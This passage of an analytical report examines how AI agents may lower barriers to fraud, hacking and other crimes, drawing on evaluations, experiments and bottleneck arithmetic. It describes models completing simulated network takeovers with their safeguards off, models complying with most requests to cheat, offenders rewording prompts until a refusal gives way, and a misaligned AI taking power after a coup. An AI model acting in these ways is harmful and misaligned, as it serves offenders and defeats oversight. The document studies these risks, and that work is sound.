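Anthropic and Hughes and colleagues still disagree about how much skill a user needs. Anthropic holds that less skilled people now get AI to do hands-on work inside networks, while Hughes and colleagues hold that only people with existing skill use it effectively. They may disagree partly over what counts as skilled, since an account that looks unskilled to a company's threat analysts may belong to someone forum members would consider quite competent. But neither side followed the same people before and after they began using an agent, so neither can show what a particular novice gained. The evidence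 that agents let competent people do the work of specialists in other fields is good, but the evidence that they let complete beginners do it is much weaker.

### A controlled test of advice

Controlled tests don't depend on who gets noticed, because the researchers choose the questions and record every answer. In *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026), Mai, Gausen and colleagues at the AI Security Institute tested 14 language models on romance scams, impersonation of chief executives and identity theft. For each version of a scenario, they wrote a sequence of 12 prompts, two for each of six stages from planning to expansion. Some sequences stated a criminal purpose and others gave an innocent one. The researchers also varied whether the imagined offender was a person without technical skill, a person with it or an organised group.

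Another AI model graded the answers on a six-point scale. Of 20,088 answers, 88.5% scored one or two for actionability, meaning the answering model either refused or gave only generic information. Only 5.6% scored four or more, the level at which the material was ready to use. Among models modified to remove their safeguards, the share was 22.5%.

The AI Security Institute's *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime* also reports that larger and newer models showed no similar increase. The main difference was safety training, so the low scores suggest that safeguards worked more than that the models lacked ability. The forum complaints about jailbreaks are consistent with this.

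The test probably understates what a persistent fraudster could get, because its prompts were fixed and a real user would follow up on a vague answer by rephrasing the question or asking for more. It may also overstate the danger, because someone still has to use the ready-to-use material. The unskilled offender existed only in the wording of the prompts, so Mai and colleagues could not observe whether a novice would have understood the answers. The AI grader also agreed with human experts on actionability somewhat less than the experts agreed with one another (0.72 against 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement).

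More importantly, this study tested assistance rather than execution. The user of an agent like the one Gressel and colleagues built would not have to learn anything about persuasion. An agent could therefore do more for an unskilled fraudster than the low scores for advice suggest.

### A controlled test of execution

For hacking, the institute tests execution directly on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practice attacks. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network with about 20 machines. Taking it over requires 32 steps in sequence, which the institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

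Models improved quickly on this range. With the same computing budget, a leading model from August 2024 completed 1.7 steps on average, and one from February 2026 completed 9.8. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps. It did so in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. By May, a newer version had completed the range in six of ten attempts.

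The formula for long tasks helps to explain such jumps. If all 32 steps were equally hard, an agent would need to complete each step 96% of the time to finish three attacks in ten, and 98% of the time to finish six in ten. A small improvement at each step, including in recovering from errors, would double the number of completed attacks.

The institute then built harder ranges, including Zero Energy, which has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), which also notes that a setup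 error had given the model a head start. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by urging organisations to reassess their resilience, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

These results settle one part of the argument about skill by showing that an agent can now find its way through a reasonably secure network without step-by-step guidance. That used to take an expert. The forum users who said in 2024 and 2025 that AI was useful only to people who could correct its code were describing much weaker systems.

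The institute switched off the models' safeguards for Zero Energy, so a member of the public could not repeat the test with the same models. Open-weight models offer a way around the safeguards, but they are less capable. In July 2026, the AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the leading closed models. At that lag, they would match the April version of Mythos Preview by about November 2026, though the institute cautioned that it could not predict from its estimate whether they would repeat such a large jump. A full-length run on The Last Ones cost about $46 with the strongest open-weight model the institute tested, so the price would not stop many people.

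### What an undefended range cannot show

On a real network, security staff may notice an intruder, cut off their access and repair the weakness. The institute's July report acknowledges that its simulated networks had no active defenders or defensive software, and that an agent was not penalized for setting off an alert. Zero Energy has stronger controls, but it also had no security team.

That omission could make a large difference over a long attack. If each of 32 steps carried a 5% chance of being noticed and stopped, an agent that never made a technical mistake would still finish only 19% of the time. With a 2% chance per step, it would finish 52% of the time. Testing on a range with no defenders can't show which figure is more realistic, or whether an agent could learn to attract less notice. An experienced intruder knows when to stop and wait, and this may be one of the harder skills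 for an agent to replace.

Real operations provide some evidence that agents can succeed against live organisations. The French-speaking activist got into at least a third of the 42 targets. But the quality of the targets' defences is unknown, and political parties and small media outlets are unlikely to have had the best security teams.

The Last Ones also leaves out the beginning and end of the crime script. The agent starts with access to the network and stops once it has taken control, so it does not have to break in, sell anything or collect a ransom. On all these ranges, the institute's specialists set up the agent and told it what to achieve. The tests therefore measure the agent's skill in the middle of an attack, with an expert handling the other parts. A novice would have to manage those parts alone, and they were where people on the forums got stuck even with finished software.

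## Accomplices, conscience and second thoughts

Offenders who cannot carry out part of a crime alone have usually had to recruit someone else. Other people cost money, and they may refuse to help, tell the police or talk carelessly. An AI agent that does the work instead removes much of that risk. It can also reduce the moral discomfort of acting in person and leave the offender less time to reconsider.

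### The chance that somebody talks

A simple model gives each person who knows about a crime the same small chance of giving it away, on purpose or by accident. If n people know, each leaks at a rate of p per year, and the secret has to last t years, the chance of at least one leak is

$$P = 1 - e^{-npt}$$

Suppose p is 0.02, or one leak per person every 50 years on average. Ten people then have an 18% chance of exposure within a year, while someone acting alone has a 2% chance. Over five years the figures are 63% and 10%.

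The formula simplifies one that *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) used to argue that a faked moon landing would have come to light long ago. Grimes estimated the leak rate from three real scandals, including the mass surveillance that Edward Snowden revealed, and got values from about 0.000004 to 0.000245 per year. The 0.02 assumed here is roughly 80 to 5,000 times higher. At Grimes's highest rate, ten people would have a 0.2% chance of exposure within a year.

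Grimes meant these estimates as lower bounds, because they divide each leak among an organisation's whole staff. For the surveillance case, he counted all 30,000 employees of the National Security Agency, most of whom probably knew nothing about it. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, points out a bias in the other direction, because Grimes used only conspiracies that were exposed and nobody can count those that stayed secret. In all three cases, the people who exposed the wrongdoing had discovered it rather than plotted it. The risk of exposure therefore depends on how many people could find out as well as how many take part.

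A constant leak rate is also unrealistic. *Suspicious conspiracy theories* uses the philosopher Charles Pigden's term "defectible" for a conspiracy whose members have little to lose and much to gain by talking. A gang member who can trade information for a shorter sentence has far more reason to talk than one who has just received his share. One arrest may also lead to several confessions, so leaks are not independent. Some offences need secrecy only briefly, and at the assumed rate a group of ten has less than a 2% chance of a leak over a month.

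The formula is therefore more useful for comparisons than for predictions. As long as the total risk is small, ten people are about ten times as likely as one to give a crime away, whatever the leak rate. People who leave also remember what they saw, so n grows with staff turnover. Gressel and colleagues could describe romance-baiting in detail because former workers were willing to talk.

Recruitment adds a risk that the formula leaves out. Suppose an offender needs nine accomplices, half the people approached refuse, and one in 20 of those who refuse tells the police. The offender then has a 36% chance of being reported before the team is complete.

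Offenders don't have to recruit AI agents, but the company that runs a commercial agent might report them. If the company's monitoring exposed lone offenders at a rate of 0.18 per year, their total risk would return to the 18% that a group of ten faced. An offender who runs an open-weight model privately avoids that monitoring.

### Cooperation as a restraint on power

With 100 conspirators, the same assumptions give an 86% chance of exposure within a year. Seizing control of a country generally requires many more people to cooperate. Soldiers have to follow orders, officials have to carry out decisions, and supporters have to believe the new leader will reward them. Any of these groups can refuse to help. In August 1991, an elite KGB unit declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed soon after.

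Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, argue that AI could remove this restraint by replacing the people whose cooperation a coup requires. *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, an essay on how military technology shapes politics, suggests that robot soldiers might follow orders that human soldiers would balk at. In both arguments, the main change is that the plotter no longer needs anyone's consent. Secrecy would also become easier, but a small plot could fail for lack of support even if nobody leaked it.

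One reply is that opponents would gain from AI too. According to the same essay, individual hackers and saboteurs could still disrupt large systems even if rulers can ignore mass protests. But disruption is a weaker check than refusal because it comes after the ruler has acted and may also harm the public.

Another reply, from a commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, is that plotters would have to rely on AI systems with few people to oversee them, which would make it easier for a misaligned system to take power for itself. This risk gives a selfish plotter a reason to hesitate, but it also makes the attempt more dangerous for everyone else.

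Rulers may also be unwilling to give up human command. According to War on the Rocks, an online magazine on military affairs, China's leadership has purged commanders it distrusts and hopes AI will compensate for their failings. Yet in 2025 the army's newspaper published 153 articles insisting that a human commander must have the last word when operations use AI, up from 45 in 2018. These public statements are weak evidence of what the army would do in a crisis. A human commander with final authority could also be personally loyal to the ruler, and keeping one person in charge does not preserve the restraint that comes from needing many people who might disagree.

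### Cheating through a machine

Most people want to think of themselves as honest, which makes doing wrong in person unpleasant. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested whether acting through a machine makes dishonesty easier in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. Their 13 experiments involved more than 8,000 people, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*.

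Participants saw ten rolls of a die and earned one cent for each point they reported. Everyone saw the same rolls, which were worth 35 cents if reported truthfully. Reporting ten sixes earned 60 cents, so nobody could gain more than 25 cents by cheating. In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 597 Americans to report the rolls themselves or to instruct a simple machine in one of three ways.

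| What the participant did | Honest (approximate) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Reported the rolls in person | 95% | 90–98% |
| Wrote a rule for each possible roll | 75% | 67–81% |
| Chose example data to train the machine | 50% | 43–60% |
| Set a dial between accuracy and profit | 15% | 8–19% |

In a second experiment, people could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty rates were almost the same as in the first experiment.

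Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to how easily each method lets people avoid stating the lie. Someone who turns a dial towards profit never has to write "report a six when I roll a one". People who wrote rules did have to state the lie, but they still cheated more than people who reported the rolls themselves, which the researchers had not predicted. This suggests that distance from the act may matter even when the instruction is explicit.

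The 15% figure needs some care, because only the dial's most extreme setting for accuracy counted as honest. Someone who left the dial near the middle counted as a partial cheat but may not have thought of this as lying.

People usually instruct today's agents in words, and the results for written instructions were less dramatic. When 390 participants wrote instructions for a human assistant and for a chatbot, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, with no clear difference between those for the human and those for the chatbot. In another game, participants had to declare earnings subject to a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. They intended machines to declare 82.9% of the earnings and humans 85.0%. People were therefore only slightly more willing to cheat through a machine than through a human, if at all. An agent that accepts a broad goal such as "make as much money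 as possible" may work more like the dial.

### Who carries out the instruction

The larger difference was in the assistants' behavior. In the die game, human assistants fully complied with 42% of requests to cheat as much as possible, compared with 93% for GPT-4. In the tax game, the rates were 26% and 61%. The human assistants earned a bonus for following instructions, so many gave up money to avoid cheating.

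However, people did not always refuse outright more often than AI models did. In the working-paper version of Köbis and colleagues' study, humans and GPT-4 each behaved honestly in 35% of cases in the tax game when told to cheat fully. But 39% of the humans cheated only a little, compared with 4% for GPT-4. An uneasy accomplice may do only part of what the offender asked, which can still reduce the harm.

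The researchers also tested reminders meant to discourage four models from cheating. Without a reminder, Llama 3.3 complied with 79% of requests to cheat fully in the die game, and GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each complied with 98%. General statements about fairness influenced GPT-4 but had little effect on the three newer models. Only an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, placed at the end of the user's message, made all four models usually respond honestly. A company would have to write such a ban for every kind of wrongdoing it wanted to prevent, and an offender running an open-weight model could leave the bans out.

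All four models are now old, but newer agents do not necessarily refuse more. The phone-operating agents described earlier almost never refused misuse tasks in 2026.

### Whether small lies predict serious crimes

Although the die game involved only 25 cents, there is some reason to take it seriously, because other researchers have linked cheating in it to fare-dodging, misconduct at school and deceptive sales practices. Cheating in the tax game also had a victim, since any money that participants kept back reduced a charitable donation. But these are all minor forms of dishonesty, and nobody in the experiments risked prison or saw a victim suffer.

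Serious crime also leaves less room for self-deception. Someone who wants an agent to take a stranger's savings must usually tell it something close to that, so the dial is a poor guide to such crimes. The results probably apply best to offences that people can describe to themselves as ordinary business, such as exaggerating an insurance claim or publishing false reviews. A broad instruction could lead an agent to commit these without the user spelling out the dishonest part.

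The participants were ordinary members of the public, most of whom were honest when acting in person. Delegating the task was enough to make some of them cheat, and in that respect they resembled marginal offenders. Committed fraudsters already accept what they do, so moral distance would change their behaviour less. The finding that a machine is less likely than a hired stranger to refuse matters more in their case.

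Other evidence suggests that acting through a machine does not remove blame in other people's eyes. In experiments reported in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026), participants judged an unfair division of money less acceptable when a machine made it on someone's behalf than when a person did. Fear of disapproval may therefore still restrain people who expect others to find out. The review *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) reports that delegation can even encourage cooperative behaviour under some conditions.

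Köbis and colleagues repeated their main comparisons with new participants, but no independent team appears to have published a replication. The nearest check is of a different experiment, in which AI-generated advice to be dishonest increased dishonest behaviour by about 15%. Deer, Krishna and Zhang (2025), in *Replication Report*, reproduced that experiment's main results computationally, which supports the original calculations but does not show that the effect would recur with new participants.

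### Time to change one's mind

Effort also takes time, during which a person's anger can fade or they can lose interest. The best evidence comes from US laws that make people wait between buying a handgun and receiving it. Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2017), in *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths*, compared states before and after they changed these laws between 1970 and 2014. They estimated that waiting periods reduced gun homicides by about 17% and gun suicides by 7–11%.

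The finding on homicide is less secure than the one on suicide. *Looking Down the Barrel of a Loaded Gun* (Edwards, Nesson and colleagues, 2018) also studied delays in buying handguns. It found that gun suicides fell by a few per cent, without a significant rise in other suicides, but that homicides did not change significantly. States that adopt waiting periods may differ from other states in ways that are hard to adjust for. A waiting period also does little to delay somebody who already owns a gun, so these estimates average over many people whom the laws hardly affected.

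Nobody appears to have measured how many would-be fraudsters or hackers give up partway, but an example shows how much delay could matter. Suppose 5% of the people preparing an offence abandon it each week. If the work takes six weeks, 26% give up before finishing, compared with fewer than 1% if an agent completes it in a day. The number of completed offences rises by about 35%, with the same number of people starting.

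Somebody who writes every message to a fraud victim has to keep deciding to continue, and the fraud stops if they do nothing. An agent carries on until somebody tells it to stop, so second thoughts prevent further harm only if the user acts on them. Requiring the agent to get its user's approval at intervals would restore some of these decision points, though a committed user would approve each time.

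Online warnings create a much shorter pause. Maimon, Alper and colleagues (2014), in *Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System*, let intruders break into decoy computers, some of which displayed a warning. Intruders who saw the warning stayed for less time, though they did not leave at once. Prichard, Wortley and colleagues (2022) tested warnings on a decoy website that advertised pornography close to the legal limit. Warnings about illegality or police tracing persuaded some visitors to turn back. The warnings in both studies interrupted people and also told them about a risk, so the studies cannot show what the pause alone achieved. The effect may also be brief, as with the British advertisements about booters described earlier.

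Warnings are also weaker against agents because a person has to read them. If an agent breaks into a computer or browses a website for its user, the warning reaches the software, and the person who might have reconsidered never sees it. Warnings would probably work better if they appeared while someone was giving the agent its instructions.

### When the model refuses

A model that refuses to help with harm can provide the same check as an unwilling human accomplice. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, notes that seizures of power have historically needed many people's help, and asks Claude to refuse such help as those people might have done. But the document covers Anthropic's general-access models, and some of the company's specialised models do not fully fit it. If a government can obtain a model that lacks this refusal,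 the refusal in public models does little to restrain that government's power.

People decide whether to refuse more independently than copies of a model do. If a plan needed ten strangers, each as willing to comply as the human assistants in the die game, all ten would agree about once in 6,000 attempts. Ten copies of a model that complies with 93% of requests would all agree about half the time if they responded independently, and 93% of the time if they all responded alike. Real offenders choose accomplices they expect to agree, so the one-in-6,000 figure exaggerates the contrast. But they would still have to find ten such people, whereas one compliant model can fill all ten roles.

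This correlation can also help defenders. A developer can train every copy of a model it hosts to refuse a task at once, while nobody could persuade every potential accomplice in a country to refuse. But a jailbreak that works on one copy will probably work on the others until the developer blocks it.

Unless an AI company follows up on a refusal, the offender loses only the time it takes to try again. If each rewording of a request has an independent 1% chance of success, someone who tries 100 versions has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. A human accomplice who received 100 such requests would remember the earlier ones and might well call the police. An AI company can come closer to this by tracking refused requests across an account, then closing the account or alerting the authorities.

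A model may also have less information than an accomplice would. An offender can divide a crime into innocent-looking tasks and give each to a separate session, so no session contains enough information to justify a refusal. People can take part in a crime unwittingly too, but they may recognise it later from a news report and come forward.

Offenders can also choose which model to ask. In an additional experiment by Köbis and colleagues, participants chose an assistant after seeing each one's past reports of die rolls. They preferred dishonest assistants, and were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. In a market where users can compare models, offenders would therefore choose the most compliant ones.

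Honest users might also gradually abandon models that refuse. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) presents a theoretical model in which people choose AI agents to deal with others on their behalf. Moral agents increase cooperation at first, but they can then make cooperative preferences rarer among people, which reduces demand for moral agents. The result concerns simple games rather than crime, and a law requiring every provider to refuse the same harmful tasks would limit users' ability to switch.

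## The obstacles that remain, and which matter most

Even an agent that never refuses is of limited use to someone who cannot collect the money or obtain the materials. As agents take over more of the other work, the number of completed offences depends increasingly on the steps agents cannot do.

### The arithmetic of a bottleneck

Suppose that a fraud takes 100 hours of human work and an agent takes over 80 of them. The same person can then finish five frauds in the time that one used to take. In general, if an agent takes over a share a of the human work, output per person rises by a factor of at most

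$$\frac{1}{1-a}$$

Automating 80% of the work limits the gain to a factor of 5, and automating 90% limits it to a factor of 10. These limits applied to the espionage campaign described earlier. Computer engineers use the same arithmetic, called Amdahl's law, to calculate how much faster a program runs when they speed up one part of it.

The last few hours of human work matter most. If the agent takes over 95 of the 100 hours instead of 90, output doubles, and if it takes over 99, the user can produce 100 times as much as without it. Time spent supervising the agent reduces these gains. If the agent takes over 90 hours but the user spends five checking its work, 15 hours of human work remain and output rises less than sevenfold.

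The formula assumes that human labour is the only thing in short supply. But some steps depend on other things, such as bank accounts, and the tightest step then sets the total:

$$\text{completed offences} = \min(K_1, K_2, \dots, K_n)$$

Here each K is the number of offences that one step of the crime script can handle in a month. The step with the smallest K is the bottleneck.

Suppose a fraud group persuades 20 people a month to pay, and controls enough bank accounts to receive 25 payments a month before the banks freeze them. If an agent takes over 90% of the persuasion work, the same staff could persuade 200 people a month. The group can still receive only 25 payments, so completed frauds rise by 25% rather than tenfold.

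The bottleneck also determines which countermeasures work. Before the group had the agent, a warning campaign that halved the number of people persuaded would have cut its frauds from 20 to 10. With the agent, the same campaign would still leave 100 people willing to pay, four times as many as the accounts can handle, so it would prevent no frauds. Freezing half the accounts would cut frauds from 25 to about 12.

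The group would probably adapt. It could choose the 25 richest of the 200 people. If their average loss were $8,000 instead of $4,000, total losses would rise from $80,000 to $200,000 a month, although the number of frauds would rise only from 20 to 25. The group could also pay more for accounts, or have its idle typists recruit people who have them. A bottleneck limits growth only while offenders cannot widen it with money or labour.

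Hughes and colleagues use a model of how cybercrimes grow that separates barriers to entry, which keep newcomers out, from bottlenecks, which stop offenders from expanding. An AI agent that lowers a barrier to entry might add many offenders but few offences if the newcomers have to compete for the same money launderers.

### Getting paid

Online shops that advertised through spam are the best-measured case of a payment bottleneck. In 2010, computer scientists attempted 120 purchases of medicines, replica watches, software and other goods from such shops and traced where the payments went. The sellers could choose from thousands of web hosts, and new web addresses cost under a dollar each in bulk. But three banks handled payments for over 95% of the spam-advertised goods, and finding a new bank took a seller days or weeks.

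In November 2011, companies whose products the shops were counterfeiting began complaining to the card networks. After a complaint, the account nearly always stopped working within 30 days. Researchers kept placing orders and recorded what happened after each account disappeared.

| After an account disappeared | Accounts with a complaint (48) | Other accounts (185) |
|---|---|---|
| Seller used the same bank again | 10% | 36% |
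| Seller moved to another bank | 69% | 45% |
| No further order succeeded | 21% | 18% |

Complaints therefore made sellers change banks much more often than they shut sellers down. A seller that moved could lose a deposit of over $1 million at the old bank. Sellers of pirated software did worse than the rest, probably because one manufacturer pursued every new account they opened. No further order succeeded after 6 of the 16 software accounts that drew complaints, compared with 8 of the 44 that drew none. Two software sellers kept their banks by dropping the complaining company's products.

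The complaints also led sellers to make buying harder for their own customers. One pharmacy network started asking new customers for photo identification to keep out undercover buyers. One of the network's marketers complained that only about 10% of orders were now going through.

Password theft has a different bottleneck, which is moving the money where the bank cannot recover it. US banks have to reimburse customers for transfers they did not authorise. In *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?*, Florêncio and Herley (2011) argue that if a password were enough to move money irreversibly and without trace, any customer could empty their own account and claim the money back. Banks therefore make sure they can reverse such transfers. Thieves get round this by using money mules, who receive stolen money and forward it by a method that nobody can reverse. Many mules think they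 have a real job. In a typical case, the thief sends a mule $9,000 and the mule forwards $8,100, keeping $900 as commission. When the bank takes back the $9,000, the mule loses $8,100.

Most mules handle only one transfer before they become useless. A single network of infected computers was capturing about 300,000 banking passwords a year, so using them all would have taken roughly as many mules. Florêncio and Herley cite Cisco's estimate that there could be as many as 10,000 stolen passwords for each one the available mules could handle. They also point out that sellers offered stolen passwords for 5% or less of the money in the accounts, which implies that emptying an account was by far the harder part. But nobody had observed a sale at those prices, so they are weak evidence, and the shortage of mules is more convincing.

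These findings apply less directly to scams in which victims send the money themselves, because the bank has less reason to reverse a payment its customer made. The fraudster still needs somewhere to receive the money.

Payment obstacles can also put off customers. Pandey, Brunt and McCoy (2017), in *Undermining Cybercrime*, analysed the leaked customer database of a booter, covering July 2014 to July 2016. During that time, researchers and police disrupted the PayPal payments that booters relied on, and the site switched to Bitcoin. Customers who had used ordinary payment methods were unlikely to make the switch. These customers were mostly casual offenders, and Bitcoin was less familiar then, so a similar measure might achieve less today.

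### Whether cryptocurrency has removed the limit

Stablecoins are cryptocurrencies designed to hold a steady value, usually one dollar. They let people send money abroad within minutes without a bank. In 2025 they accounted for 84% of illicit cryptocurrency transactions by value, according to Fortune (2026). A single token linked to Russian sanctions evasion inflated that figure, so it overstates how important stablecoins are to ordinary criminals. PYMNTS's *Crypto Crime Hits Record Levels as Nation-States Dodge Sanctions* puts the usual share at roughly 60%.

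Money laundering through cryptocurrency grew from $10 billion in 2020 to $82 billion in 2025, according to estimates from Chainalysis, a company that sells cryptocurrency tracing (The Record, *Chinese money launderers moved more than $16 billion of illicit crypto*). Chinese-language networks moved about a fifth of the 2025 total. They advertise on the messaging service Telegram and work through marketplaces that hold the customer's money until the launderer delivers. A fraudster who once had to recruit money mules can now pay a specialist to do all the laundering.

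This has clearly loosened the limit but not removed it. The laundering networks depend on centralised marketplaces, which Asia Times describes as the anchor of their operations, so closing one could disrupt many launderers at once. Unlike cash, stablecoins can also be frozen by their issuers. According to *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* by Chainalysis, this happens often enough that stablecoins can be a poor tool for criminals. Launderers have been moving away from the large exchanges, where people convert cryptocurrency into ordinary money, "potentially because exchanges can freeze funds", according to Chainalysis, quoted by CoinGeek. They can instead trade directly with one another from wallets that no company controls. The *Targeted Report on Stablecoins and Unhosted Wallets* (2026) from FATF, the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, highlights this risk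 and recommends stronger controls.

Instant bank payments probably loosen the limit as well, since they give banks less time to stop a suspicious transfer. They still require an account in somebody's name. An AI agent could operate such an account once it was open, but it could not pass an in-person identity check.

Agents might weaken the bottleneck more by recruiting mules. Florêncio and Herley described mule recruitment as a separate deception, in which the thief persuades a stranger to accept a fake job. An agent that can keep up a romance fraud for weeks could presumably also do this, with thousands of people at once. Banks would still freeze each account after a few transfers, so thieves would need a constant supply of new recruits. Nobody appears to have measured whether agents have made mules easier to find.

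### More attacks, the same income

Ransomware gangs break into an organisation's computers, lock or steal its data and demand payment. The attacks they claimed rose by 50% in 2025, but the share of victims who paid fell to a record low of 28%, according to Chainalysis figures in The Record. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%* gives the share as 29%, down from 63% the year before.

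The reported 8% fall in payments is misleading because it compares a first estimate for 2025 ($820 million) with a revised one for 2024 ($892 million). The first estimate for 2024 was $813 million, so the gangs' income was flat on a like-for-like basis. They had many more victims but earned about a third less for each attack they claimed.

The number of attacks may have grown by less than 50%, though. Gangs mainly publish the names of victims who have not paid, so their lists would grow if fewer victims paid, even without more attacks. Neither source attributes the rise to AI.

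The gangs' income was flat, but they did not attack less. Check Point Research (2026) counted an average of 707 listed victims a month in the first quarter of 2026. That was about 5% more than a year earlier, excluding one gang whose mass campaign had inflated the previous year's figures.

It did not spare the victims either. In a survey by the security company Sophos (2026), the average cost of recovering from an attack, excluding any ransom, rose by 11% to $1.7 million. The median ransom fell from $1 million to $769,000. Limiting what offenders earn reduces harm only if they attack less as a result, and there is little sign of that here.

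### Work that needs hands

Some offences require physical work that an agent on a computer cannot do. The best test of how much AI helps with such work is a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience had up to 39 four-hour sessions to complete tasks modelled on those needed to produce a virus. Of these, 77 could use the leading language models as well as the internet, and the other 76 could use only the internet. Neither group received training in the tasks, and the models ran without their usual safety filters.

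Four of the 77 people with language models completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference is well within chance, and with so few successes, the trial could have missed a moderate benefit or disadvantage. People with the models got further on average, and a larger share of them completed each of 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Pooling the results, the researchers estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Even if the true figure for the core tasks were 2.62, only about 17% of people with a model would have completed them.

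Language models help novices far more with tasks done on a computer than with laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and outperformed experts on three of the four sets of tasks for which expert results were available. The models alone often did better than the novices using them. Accuracy on set problems and success in a laboratory are different measures, but the contrast suggests that the main obstacle is carrying out the work rather than knowing what to do.

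The trial participants' experience fits this. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, presumably because videos show how to do things by hand. Over the eight weeks, participants with access to the models came to think less of them, while participants without access became more convinced that the models would have helped. The models also made frequent mistakes on one task that required detailed technical planning.

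The models in the trial are now well over a year old, and newer ones probably make fewer of those mistakes. A model that watched through a camera and corrected the user's technique might help with the manual work too. Laboratory automation could change the result more. If a company's machines carry out experiments that customers order online, the customer needs no manual skill, and an agent could place the order. The obstacle would then be the company's checks on customers and orders.

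Only nine of the 153 novices, about one in 17, completed the core tasks within eight weeks, but even a small number of capable newcomers matters for an offence that could kill many people. However, Hong and colleagues gave everyone an equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, so the trial measured only the obstacle of skill. An attacker would also have to obtain the laboratory and materials without attracting attention.

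### Agents that hire people

An agent could also get physical work done by paying someone. RentAHuman, a marketplace launched in February 2026, lets AI agents post tasks for human workers. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) covers all 303 tasks visible on the site two weeks after its launch. Software posted at least 99 of them (32.7%), though a person may have been directing it in some cases. The median pay was $25 per worker.

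Mehta and Deshkumar sorted 35 plainly abusive tasks into six categories: opening accounts for other people, impersonating somebody else, gathering information about places or people, manipulating social media, bypassing login checks and exploiting referral bonuses. Elsewhere in the paper they count 51 abusive tasks, so the share of tasks that were abusive was between 12% and 17%. Earlier researchers found a higher share, roughly 30%, on an ordinary freelance site, so abuse of this kind does not depend on AI.

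Workers seem to have completed very few tasks through the marketplace. Posters filled between 1% and 2.5% of the 12,049 places for workers, depending on which of the paper's conflicting figures is used. One of the researchers applied for a task, followed an Instagram page as instructed, and was neither accepted nor paid. Another task, which Mehta and Deshkumar present as a complete route from software to physical action, was a timed delivery to a named person in Barcelona. It appears to be the same request that Krook (2026) quotes in full in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, in which an agent asked for someone to bring its user a cold Pepsi.

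Krook's main concern is that legal responsibility may be unclear, because a hired worker may not know that a task is part of a crime and an AI agent cannot have criminal intent. Workers' ignorance also weakens the restraint that accomplices provide, because people cannot refuse to take part in a crime they do not recognise. The workers on RentAHuman had little information to judge by, since the site labelled the poster as human in 300 of the 303 tasks.

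Hired strangers are best suited to simple errands, such as making a phone call, taking a photograph or collecting a parcel. Work that needs an expert is harder to disguise, because an expert is more likely to see what it is for. Each worker is also a potential witness, and payments leave records. The site could block many of these tasks. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple screening rules that caught 51 abusive tasks and flagged one harmless task by mistake. They devised the rules after studying the same tasks, so the rules would probably do worse against new ones, especially if posters knew what the rules were.

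### Identities, computing and traces

Offenders need accounts to contact victims, receive money and use AI models. The price of an account depends largely on how thoroughly the company providing it checks its customers. On RentAHuman, people posting jobs offered workers $12–15 to open an email account and $150 for a verified account on a financial platform.

Companies can raise these prices, though not always for long. Researchers once paid about $5,000 for 120,000 fake Twitter accounts, roughly four cents each, and used them to help Twitter recognise accounts from the same sellers. Immediately afterwards, Twitter suspended 90% of newly bought accounts on arrival, so a buyer had to pay for ten to get one that worked. Two weeks later it was suspending only half. So the cost of a working account rose from about four cents to 40, then fell to eight.

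Computing power is a weaker obstacle, since the test attacks described earlier cost only about $50 each and anyone whose account a provider closes can still use open-weight models.

An offender's risk of being traced depends on how much of the offence leaves records outside their control. Most cryptocurrency payments remain on a public ledger, where investigators can follow them years later, and suppliers of materials keep customer records. Agents do not remove these traces, and may add to them by leaving logs with an AI company. Tracing does little to deter someone in a country that will not prosecute, or an attacker who does not expect to survive. It can still help police stop an attack while it is being prepared.

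### Ranking the obstacles

An obstacle matters more if it limits offences now, if changing it affects the rate of offending, if an agent cannot remove it, and if defenders can restore or strengthen it. The table applies these four tests to obstacles in fraud, computer network intrusion, and physical attacks that could kill many people. M marks an answer based on a measurement, sometimes of a related offence, and J marks a judgement. The order within each group is also a judgement.

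| Obstacle | Limiting now? | Does offending respond? | Can an agent remove it? | Can defenders restore it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fraud** | | | | |
| 1. Receiving and moving money | Probably (J) | Yes (M) | Partly (J) | Yes, at least for a time (M) |
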